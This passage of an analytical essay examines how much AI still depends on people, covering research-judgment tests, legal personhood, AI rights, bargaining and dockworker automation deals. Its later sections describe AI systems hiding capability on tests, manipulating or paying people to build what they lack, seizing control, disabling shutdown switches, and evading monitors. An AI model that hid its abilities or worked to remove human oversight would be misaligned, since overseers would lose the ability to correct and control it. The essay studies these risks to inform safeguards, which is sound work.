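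The human advantage may still be smaller than the scores suggest. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The scoring also treats the researchers as correct, so a model that spotted a flaw they had all missed would lose a point, and the test could never show that AI had become the better judge.

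AI's judgment looks better in tests that check proposals against results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 experts open-ended research problems and measured how well they chose experiments. A separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the models' results. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best expert's result with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt.

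Choosing a problem seems to be harder for AI than solving it. The political scientists Andy Hall and Andy Myers report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar in their field has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. METR's November update on AI capabilities has similar findings. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

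In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind on specific approaches. But this comparison rewards models for predicting what people will do, so a proposal that nobody else had thought of would count as a miss.

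### AI's contribution at Anthropic

Research at an AI company mixes measurable and unmeasurable work, so the company's overall pace gives some idea of how much the human part still matters. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Ben Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

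If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and losing it would cut the pace to 1.2, a fall of 40%. The true loss would be larger, since AI already helped somewhat at the old pace. Losing the people would presumably stop most of the work, because they still choose the goals and run the company's projects. Research at Anthropic has probably not reached parity by Cotra's definition. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen of Epoch AI also answers no, based on early evidence from a test of innovation.

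The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. The estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI needs human judgment least.

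METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Those dates are years before Cotra and Greenblatt expected parity in research, let alone physical independence. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which suggests that Greenblatt's dates were too late. But Todd's extrapolation depends on AI's ability to choose good research questions following the same trend as its other abilities, and tests of research judgment give little support for that so far.

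Faster research currently makes good judgment more valuable. A researcher who picks the right question can now have AI agents explore it in a fraction of the time. This is the rising part of the path Korinek and Suh describe, where people gain as machines take over the tasks around them. These gains would end if AI learned to choose questions as well as it designs experiments.

Meanwhile, the people who remain may do a different job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 3, AI does large parts of the task and a person makes the decisions. At 4, AI does most of it and a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. Moving from 4 to 5 removes the checker. By the inequality from chess, an owner would keep paying for a checker only while the checker prevents more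 damage than the delay and the mistaken corrections cause, unless the law requires a person's approval.

The people who check AI's work may also get worse at it. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer write code or run experiments could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors, while AI produces more work for them to review. In the inequality, *d* would fall at the same time as *m*. If companies then employ far fewer researchers, control over AI's development could pass to a handful of people, like the elite in Mohseni's example.

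### Needing to know what people want

People would remain the authority on their own preferences however skilled AI became. A model that is usually right might predict that a patient will choose a shorter life with less pain, but if the patient says otherwise, the prediction was wrong. This seems to give people a role that AI can't take over.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows how much such a role could be worth to an AI that wants to serve people. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is *U*, which the robot does not know. It can carry out the plan, drop it, or ask the person, who agrees only if *U* is positive. Asking improves the expected result by

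*E*[max(*U*, 0)] − max(*E*[*U*], 0)

where *E* means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person gains 10 from the plan and a 40% chance that the person loses 10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking is worth 6, because the person will stop the plan if it is a bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person, and will even let the person switch it off.

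But the gain matters to the robot only because it cares about *U*. If it gives people's payoff a weight of *α*, as in Mohseni's model, and the plan doesn't affect its other goals, the answer is worth 4*α* to it. If *α* is zero, the answer is worth nothing to the robot, and being able to answer gives the person no leverage. People's authority over their own wishes therefore makes AI depend on them only if it is already aligned to some degree, so this dependence cannot substitute for alignment.

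The dependence can also fade in an aligned AI. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, asking is worth only 0.1, and it may not ask. It can often become that sure from what people have already said, bought or complained about, so preferences too can become a stock. That matters less than it would for skills, because an aligned AI that stopped asking would still be trying to give people what they wanted. The danger is the 1% chance that the plan is bad, and the chance that people's wishes change after the AI has stopped asking about them.

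An AI that doesn't aim to serve people might still try to learn what they want in order to manipulate them. A swindler studies a victim's hopes closely, and an advertiser may know a customer's weaknesses better than the customer does. Both depend on information about people's preferences but don't have to satisfy them.

If AI remains a tool, the same reasoning applies to its owner. People who had lost their wages would still know what they wanted, but a company that studies its customers only to sell to them would have little reason to ask them.

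## Legal authority and public consent

The law sometimes requires a company to ask people what they want even when it has no other reason to. A company may need a permit to build a data centre, and the officials who grant permits usually answer to voters. Their approval counts because of the office they hold, so an AI system could not grant the permit even if it studied the plans more carefully than any official.

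In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle called such roles *status functions*, with the general form "X counts as Y in context C." For example, a mark on paper counts as a vote if a registered voter makes it in an election. Searle also imagines a tribe whose boundary wall crumbles until only a line of stones remains. Unlike the wall, the stones are easy to cross, so they keep outsiders out only because everyone accepts them as a border.

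Of the four functions people supply to AI, legal authority may last longest. Technicians lose leverage when robots do repairs cheaply enough, and experts lose it when a company has recorded what they know. Voters keep theirs however wise machines become, because a machine's choice doesn't count as a vote. Legal authority is also spread more evenly than scarce skill, since a plumber's vote counts as much as a chip engineer's. But it lasts only as long as the rules that create it, and companies or AI systems could change, evade or ignore those rules.

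### What the law reserves for people

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested whether US law will recognise a machine as a creator. He applied to register a picture, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges noted that copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to a widow or children, and requires a signature to transfer. A machine has no lifespan, family or signature in the legal sense. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). It had already declined his parallel patent case (JD Supra, *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright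 Protection*).

Under the ruling, a person who creates something with AI's help can still be its author, so Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the practical effect will be "thin". How much the person must contribute is unsettled. Jason Allen made a picture by giving an image generator more than 600 prompts, and the Copyright Office still refused to register it, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. His lawsuit was pending in May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggested that the case might provide guidance.

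Company law reserves some board seats for *natural persons*, meaning human beings rather than companies. Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires each company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Neither rule stops directors from doing whatever an AI system recommends, and Delaware's doesn't cover limited liability companies (LLCs), which don't need a board.

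Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop the system. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, for which at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

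These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Several US states deny AI *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Idaho and Utah laws bar government entities from recognising AI as a legal person. Tennessee's House approved a fourth such bill by 93 votes to 2. It would stop courts and agencies from reading "person" in state law to include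 AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in April 2026.

Other states have considered similar laws. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and it was still moving forward on 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported a proposal that would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. In November, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and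 Aguirre, 2026) counted at least four states that prohibit AI personhood.

### Changing the rule

A rule that reserves a task for people usually costs somebody money, which gives them a reason to get rid of it. If a requirement that a person approve every loan cost banks $1 billion a year, they could spend hundreds of millions lobbying against it and still save money. The more AI could achieve without people's approval, the more its owners would pay to remove such a requirement.

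Legislatures can often change these rules by an ordinary vote. The D.C. Circuit held that an act of Congress requires a human author, and did not decide whether the Constitution does too. The EU postponed its oversight duties before most of them applied. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives defined "person" to exclude any AI system, but a similar Senate bill stalled. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that two senators feared losing almost $90 million in federal money for rural internet access because the White House opposes many state AI laws.

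Companies may not need to change the law everywhere. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of business, similar to an LLC, that an AI agent would run entirely. They think this would give the agent a company's rights in practice. US states generally let companies from other states do business with their residents, so such a company might operate even where AI itself cannot be a legal person. In 2021, South Africa, which does not examine patent applications in depth, granted a patent that named another of Thaler's machines as the inventor. Governments that compete for business weaken each other's position, as rival suppliers do, so legal authority gives people leverage only if enough governments keep the same rule.

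The lopsided votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma suggest that legislators of both parties want to reserve personhood for people. But they gave up almost nothing by voting this way, because few businesses yet depend on AI owning anything. Support might be weaker if keeping the rule meant slower growth or more expensive medicine.

### Approval that has become a formality

A bill cannot become an act of the British Parliament without the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. This requirement gives the monarch almost no influence over what the law says. Approval is *effective* if the person giving it could refuse, and would refuse when there was good reason to, and *nominal* if the person only signs.

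Even experts who intend to check a machine's advice often approve its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale for signs of cancer. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

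| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists had the authority to overrule the AI's suggestions, and they were not under the time pressure of a real waiting list. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. No patient's treatment depended on these ratings, so radiologists might be more careful at work. Still, a law that puts a qualified person in charge of a decision does not guarantee that the person will decide by their own judgment.

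Employers can make approval even more of a formality by leaving almost no time for it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. Software flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses for them. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests. If a rule required a doctor to approve each rejection, a company working this way would still need doctors, but only for a few hours a week, and they would have very little say.

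Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in politics. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Elections would continue, and people would still formally be in charge, but the laws might become too complicated for voters or politicians to understand without AI's help. People could still vote against a law, but they would be less able to tell when they should.

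When people stop checking an AI's recommendations, the loss of oversight is reversible for a while because they still have the legal power to start again. A doctor can read the file, and a parliament can reject a bill that its advisers recommend. That power is much more useful if somebody outside the system can explain what is wrong with the proposal. The EU's rules cover part of the problem by requiring developers to help overseers stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much.

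### One signature for many machines

If the law requires a person but not a particular one, an AI system or its owner can look for somebody willing. In 2012 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 people who served as directors of more than 21,500 companies, or about 770 each. They lent their names, and other people ran the companies. At the same rate, a million companies run by AI would need only about 1,300 human directors.

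Those directors would have little leverage because almost any adult could replace them, much like the people on RentAHuman who compete to collect a package. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that a company might not need even one person for long. A founder could set up an LLC, sign an agreement that binds it to follow a piece of software, and then leave. Other scholars doubt this would work, because many states dissolve an LLC that goes too long without members.

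Liability leads people to demand more before they sign. A director who could go to prison for a machine's fraud will want higher pay, or at least time to read the documents. The Kentucky proposal would increase liability by making it harder to blame the machine. Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to control AI systems and the systems' decisions to be readable in court. Such rules could make approval more effective, but most of the resulting leverage would go to the people who sign.

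An election is harder to get round in this way because nobody can lawfully cast 770 votes or buy other people's. Rules that need many people's consent therefore protect the public better than rules that need one person's. For example, if a law let an AI-run company buy farmland with one director's agreement, that director would have leverage, but requiring a local vote as well would give some to everyone in the district.

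### When AI does the enforcing

Searle's line of stones stops only people who accept it as a border or fear those who do. Laws likewise need judges to apply them and police to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a rigid law depends on the judgment of many officials, who can question it or refuse to carry it out. Governments also rely on most people to pay taxes and follow rules without being forced.

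AI could take over much of the work of running the courts, the police and the payment system. If it did, whoever controlled the software could ignore an election or a property deed, even if no law that reserves power for people had been repealed.

Today, a company that ignored the law would lose its bank accounts and customers long before anyone used force. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that law does not merely reflect who is strongest. Judges, company leaders and police officers change their behaviour when the law changes. But this argument depends on people still holding most of those jobs.

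### Trading with AI systems that have rights

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can, so that the systems have their own reason to keep the law in place. The proposal is mainly for systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from people's. At present, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would want to replace it with one that served the company better, and the system could not pursue its goals if the developer switched it off. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike first. Threatening the system with punishment would do little to deter it, because it would already expect to be switched off.

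Contracts solve a smaller version of this problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 1 if they do not trade and 3 if they do. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. The seller can cheat in the same way, so neither risks trading. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

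No court could enforce a promise between people and AI not to destroy each other, since the winner could also destroy the court. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Each trade makes both sides a little richer, and an attack would end all future trades.

Fighting also destroys things that both sides want. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting and would prefer any peaceful split that gave it more. However, the terms depend on who is likely to win. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, the AI could expect about 93% from fighting. People could get at most about 7% in a peaceful split, even though both sides would still prefer peace.

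Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every human right. They think people would be less safe if AI systems had rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also give AI systems duties, such as telling regulators how they use computing power. Property rights would make milder punishments possible, because an AI that broke these rules could lose its property.

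Hoel and Aguirre think giving AI almost any rights would lead step by step to people losing control. Salib and Goldstein partly agree, since an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it could attack safely and no longer gained from trade. They still think rights would reduce the danger overall, because without them a moderately powerful AI would have reason to fight immediately. That conclusion depends on their model, in which people and AI without rights are already close to war. If people could control such an AI in some other way, the case for giving it property rights would be weaker.

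The proposal also gives up some of the leverage that people get from their legal status. An AI that can own computers no longer needs a human to own them, and one that can sign contracts no longer needs a human director. People would lose their monopoly on these legal powers and rely instead on trade with AIs, which protects people only while they have something to sell.

### Living on property under a shared law

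In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people need not care much what machines want if both sides accept a law for settling disputes. This arrangement would not require people to have anything to sell. Once machines are far more capable, people would be like retirees choosing a country to live in. With few useful skills to offer, they would mostly want neighbours who respected their property, and they could live on the income from it. People who owned nothing would need somebody to share with them.

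Both proposals need the AI to do better by respecting people's property than by taking it. A simple version of this condition is

*G* < *T*/*r* + *L*

where *G* is what the AI would gain by taking the property and *T* is what it gains each year from trading with people. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less it values next year's gains than this year's, and *L* is what it would lose by breaking the law. Suppose that *G* is 100 and *r* is 2%. Trade worth 3 a year has a total value of 150, so trade alone is enough to protect people. If AI comes to need people less and trade falls to 0.5 a year, its total value is only 25, and the law must supply a penalty of more than 75. Salib and Goldstein rely mainly on *T*, and Hanson relies on *L*.

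The main objection is that *L* is limited by what someone can enforce. If AI systems enforce the law, people again depend on how much those systems care about them, as Mohseni argues. Developers could avoid this by building obedience to the law into the AI itself, but that is a form of alignment.

Hanson's best reply is close to Barnett's argument that AI systems may protect weaker parties out of self-interest. Suppose thousands of AI systems owned factories and computers, and none could defend its property against all the others. If the same law against theft covered people, an AI that saw others seize people's land might worry that its own property would be next. It could then help to protect people without caring about them.

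Salib and Goldstein add that law can help parties who would both prefer peace to trust each other. Suppose each side gets 10 from lasting cooperation, 6 from attacking a peaceful partner, 2 if both attack, and 0 if it is attacked while peaceful. Cooperation is the better choice if the chance that the other side will cooperate is above one in three. A public, well-tested law can raise each side's confidence above that level. It cannot help if the gain from attacking a peaceful partner is more than 10.

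History gives reason to doubt that a shared law would stay shared. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia resisted the ruling, and by the end of the decade the federal government had forced most of the Cherokee to leave. White Americans' property remained secure enough for them to keep buying and selling land, including former Cherokee land. The D.C. Circuit also notes that married women in the nineteenth century could not own the copyrights to books they wrote. Those who benefit from property law can exclude a group from it for a long time without putting their own property at risk.

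Hanson's reply is therefore most convincing where AI systems would find it hard to separate people's property from their own. If people and AI systems held shares in the same companies, under the same rules and in the same registers, cancelling the people's shares might make the AI systems' shares less secure. AI systems could much more easily take land that the law reserved for people.

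## Bargaining before the dependence ends

People can get the best terms from AI while it still needs them, but they will want those terms to last after it no longer does. By then, AI may have little reason to honor them. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem* and have studied it mostly as a cause of war.

### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Wars are puzzling because fighting destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful split should leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) shows how two countries can fail to reach such a split even when they agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's motives.

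Suppose a declining country and a rising one are dividing land that yields 100 a year for ten years. If they fought now, the declining country would have a 70% chance of winning all of it, and the war would cost each side 100. Fighting is therefore worth 600 to the declining country and 200 to the rising one. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave them 650 and 350.

But from next year, the declining country's chance of winning will be only 20%. It will then accept as little as 80 for the remaining nine years (20% of 900, minus the cost of war). Even if the rising country hands over everything in the first year, the declining country can expect only 180 in total (the first year's 100 plus 80), so it does better by fighting now.

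In Fearon's account, a declining country fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker, not a later attack. German leaders had this fear about Russia's growing army before 1914. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

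Bargaining is also harder when power shifts quickly. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of conflict that seem unrelated. In the example, if the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 67%, the rising one could buy peace with the first year's income. People would likewise find it harder to bargain over a sudden jump in AI's independence than over a slow rise.

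Mohseni applies the same reasoning to AI in a two-period model. People and AI strike a first deal. People can then halt AI development and keep that deal, or let AI become more capable and independent before bargaining again. They halt development if they expect the second deal to be worse.

In one example, the AI's alignment is 0.8, and halting development gives people a payoff of 0.95, compared with 0.63 before AI. If development continues, the AI becomes 50 times as capable, and people become productive enough to get 0.95 from 30% of the resources. A binding promise to give people 31% would therefore leave both sides better off than a halt. Without that promise, an AI that no longer needed people and had nearly all the bargaining power would leave them with a payoff of about 0.13, so people halt development and both sides miss the gains.

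Alignment can replace a promise, but only if it is very high. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power and found wasteful halts in 65% of cases with no alignment, 86% with an alignment of 0.8, and none at 0.998 or above. Moderate alignment makes halting more common because it gives people a better first deal to protect.

The model assumes that people can stop AI development everywhere, which would take far more cooperation than governments have managed so far. People may also not know when the dependence has ended. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few people still working can be replaced.

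### Why hard bargaining speeds up replacement

Using leverage can also make it run out sooner. A contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, according to Fortune (2025). A machine that did an hour's work for $50 would be too expensive at the old wage but worth buying at the new one.

Strikes give employers another reason to automate. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that port employers want automated equipment partly to make strikes and slowdowns less effective. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) reports that Harold Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association, told members they had to stop missing shifts because reliability was critical to their fight against automation.

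Employers gain the most from replacing workers when a few of them can stop a lot of work. About 250 watchmen control the gates and guard the cargo at terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. They make up about 2% of the ports' workers, but their employers say a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports that recent shipments included equipment for building AI data centres. The watchmen can ask for a lot, but cameras and automatic gates might cost the ports less than one long strike.

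Bargaining hard can still be worthwhile even if it brings replacement sooner. Suppose workers each earn $10,000 a year more than they could elsewhere and expect machines to replace them in 15 years. Each gains $150,000 in total. If they bargain hard, they each earn $40,000 a year more than elsewhere, but the machines arrive after five years, so each gains $200,000. They would lose out by bargaining hard if the machines were otherwise 30 years away, because the smaller advantage would then add up to $300,000. Workers who accept Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI within about ten years therefore have more reason to press their demands now than those who expect it to take fifty.

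Workers can also sell their employers the right to replace them, as dockworkers on the West Coast did in 1960.

### What dockworkers got for accepting machines

Work rules on the West Coast docks required employers to hire more men than they needed. For example, dockworkers sometimes had to take cargo off the pallet it arrived on and then put it back. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes why the dockworkers' union gave these rules up. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo away from ships, and the union's leaders thought change was inevitable. In 1957 they decided to let employers buy out the rules.

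Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. The minimum crew in a ship's hold fell from a customary eight to four. In return, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million already in a fund they ran jointly with the union. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits. It also guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the men's hours, but only for those who were already fully registered.

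Dockworkers hardly lost any hours over the next nine years, because trade grew so fast. Keesling's figures show that they worked about 24 million hours in both 1960 and 1969, although they moved twice as much cargo in 1969. The 1966 renewal kept the retirement money but dropped the income guarantee, a few years before the men needed it. Shipping containers then spread, and by 1977 hours had halved to 12 million, while cargo had grown another 42%.

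They got a new one by striking for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. It promised fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). The union also won a tax of $1 a ton on some containers that outsiders had packed or unpacked, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts resisted automation, and their ports gained less from containers in the 1960s than West Coast ports did, according to Air Freight News (2023). Growing trade with Asia also helped the West Coast, so the agreement accounts for only part of the difference.

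In October 2024, East and Gulf Coast dockworkers struck for three days. Employers soon agreed to a wage increase, but the dispute over automation lasted until January 2025. The full contract, published by the employers' group USMX, bans fully automated terminals and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes until 30 September 2030. For most other new technology, employers must first negotiate staffing with the union, and an arbitrator settles any remaining dispute. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day. A large terminal might save more than that by automating, but the union can also stop work if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation.

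The contract slows automation but doesn't stop it. Employers can keep adding cranes that move containers partly by themselves, as long as they hire one extra worker for each. Labor Notes points out that this is still less work than ordinary cranes would provide.

The most durable gain for East Coast dockworkers is a royalty that dates from 1960. Shippers pay it on each ton of container cargo that union members did not pack or unpack, so workers receive money for work they no longer do.

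| What dockworkers won | Year | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| West Coast income guarantee | 1960 | Dropped in 1966 |
| East Coast container royalty | 1960 | Still paid under the contract that runs to 2030 |
| West Coast guarantee of 36 hours' pay | 1972 | A pay guarantee plan was still running in 2020 |
| West Coast container tax | 1972 | Ruled illegal within months |
| East Coast ban on full automation, renewed | 2025 | Ends in September 2030 unless the union renews it |

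The 2020 entry comes from the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 2020* (2020).

These agreements show that workers can get valuable and fairly durable terms before machines replace them. But the unions could still strike after they signed, and they needed to. East Coast employers had begun keeping half of the royalties above a certain tonnage, and the union recovered that money only in the 2025 settlement. Promises were also easier to trust because neither side could overpower the courts and arbitrators. Nobody has tested whether such guarantees would survive if ports needed no dockworkers.

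The agreements also protected some people much better than others. The 1960 guarantee covered men who were already fully registered, and nobody compensated the young people who would have become dockworkers if hours had not halved. People who bargain with AI's owners today could similarly secure good terms for themselves and leave later generations with little.

### Extinction and loss of control

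AI's physical dependence on people protects them more against extinction than against losing control. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, because nobody would maintain the power plants and chip factories. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it had replaced them.

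This protection fails if the AI is indifferent to its own survival or wrongly believes that it can manage without people. It also covers only as many people as the AI needs. If a million people could run the AI production stack, the AI's dependence would give it no reason to spare the other eight billion.

AI systems could take control long before they stop needing people. Cotra thinks they might rule the world while people still do key physical tasks, and that they could manipulate or force some people into building whatever they lack, perhaps in secret. They could also pay people. A technician who repairs a data centre for a good wage may not know or care who gives the orders. AI systems could watch the work through cameras and give instructions through earpieces, as in the AI-run society that Cotra and Lee discussed.

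The time for bargaining may therefore end well before the dependence does. In Mohseni's two-period model, people's main threat is to halt AI development. Once they can no longer do that, AI may still depend on them as much as a plantation depended on its enslaved workers, and they may have as little power to make demands. For this reason, Cotra warns against waiting for obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

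### Measuring dependence

Both Cotra and Mohseni want people to track how much AI still depends on humans. Researchers could count the workers, robots and power plants in each part of the stack every year to see which groups were about to lose their leverage. Cotra also suggests using the measurements as a warning, because an AI that was trying to take over would probably try to become more self-sufficient. Investigators could look for unexplained purchases of robots or generators.

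Physical dependence should be easier to check than an AI's abilities, because a factory is hard to hide. Mohseni shows that if people will halt any AI that proves highly capable, even an aligned one may have a reason to do badly on tests deliberately. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI and testers catch 60% of attempts to hide ability. Hiding then has a 40% chance of success, so the AI gains by it whenever the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 40. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

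Measuring how much AI depends on people does not by itself give people leverage. A government that learned a country's chip factories could run without staff would still need an offer or a threat to bargain with.

### Keeping the ability to impose costs

Once AI doesn't need people, their only remaining leverage is the ability to hurt it. They might preserve that ability by keeping control of electricity supplies or the machines that make chips. But Powell's work suggests that a country may go to war because it expects to lose more by deterring an enemy forever than by trying to remove the threat. An AI that had to guard against a shutdown indefinitely might likewise prefer to remove people's ability to shut it down.

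Attacking first is more tempting if it brings a large advantage. In Fearon's model, peace is stable only if each side gets at least as much from it as from a surprise attack. Suppose either side would win 75% of the time if it struck first, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of what they are dividing by fighting. Each side then needs at least 65% to stay peaceful, and no split can give both that much. Relying on a single switch that an AI could disable in one attack might therefore make an attack more likely. Control spread across many power plants, each with its own staff, would be safer because no first attack could remove all of it.

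People also need penalties to stop less aligned AI systems from displacing aligned ones. Suppose that AI systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A version that leaves 20% to people will then grow more slowly than one that leaves nothing. Mohseni finds that the aligned version can hold out only if

*fq* ≥ *x*

where *x* is the share that aligned systems leave to people, *q* is the chance that monitors catch a misaligned system, and *f* is the fraction of its resources that it then loses. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems, each one caught must lose at least 40% of its resources. A penalty can also take the form of a developer retiring the system or customers leaving it.

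If the monitors are AI systems too, they catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads among them. Suppose they would catch half of offenders if all the monitors were aligned, and each offender caught loses 80% of its resources. Misaligned systems then die out if they start with less than half of all resources but take over if they start with more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group they watch.

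The result depends on the assumption that systems which keep more for themselves spread faster. Developers currently decide which systems to copy, and they could favour those that treat people well. But competition may push them towards systems that earn more, and they can reject only the misaligned systems they can recognise. One very well aligned AI would not be enough either, because it would give resources away while its rivals grew.

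### Agreements that still bind later

An early agreement is most useful if it transfers something immediately. Fearon observes that a rising country can gain by giving up some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. An AI company could similarly hand over shares or control of some of its data centres now, instead of promising to make payments after it stops needing workers. The jointly run fund of 1960 worked partly this way, because once the employers had paid money in, they could not take it back without the union's consent.

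The declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall. People might try to do this with a law that automatically cut off an AI company's electricity if the company stopped paying an agreed dividend. But if hospitals relied on the company's systems by then, voters would probably want to repeal the law before the power was cut.

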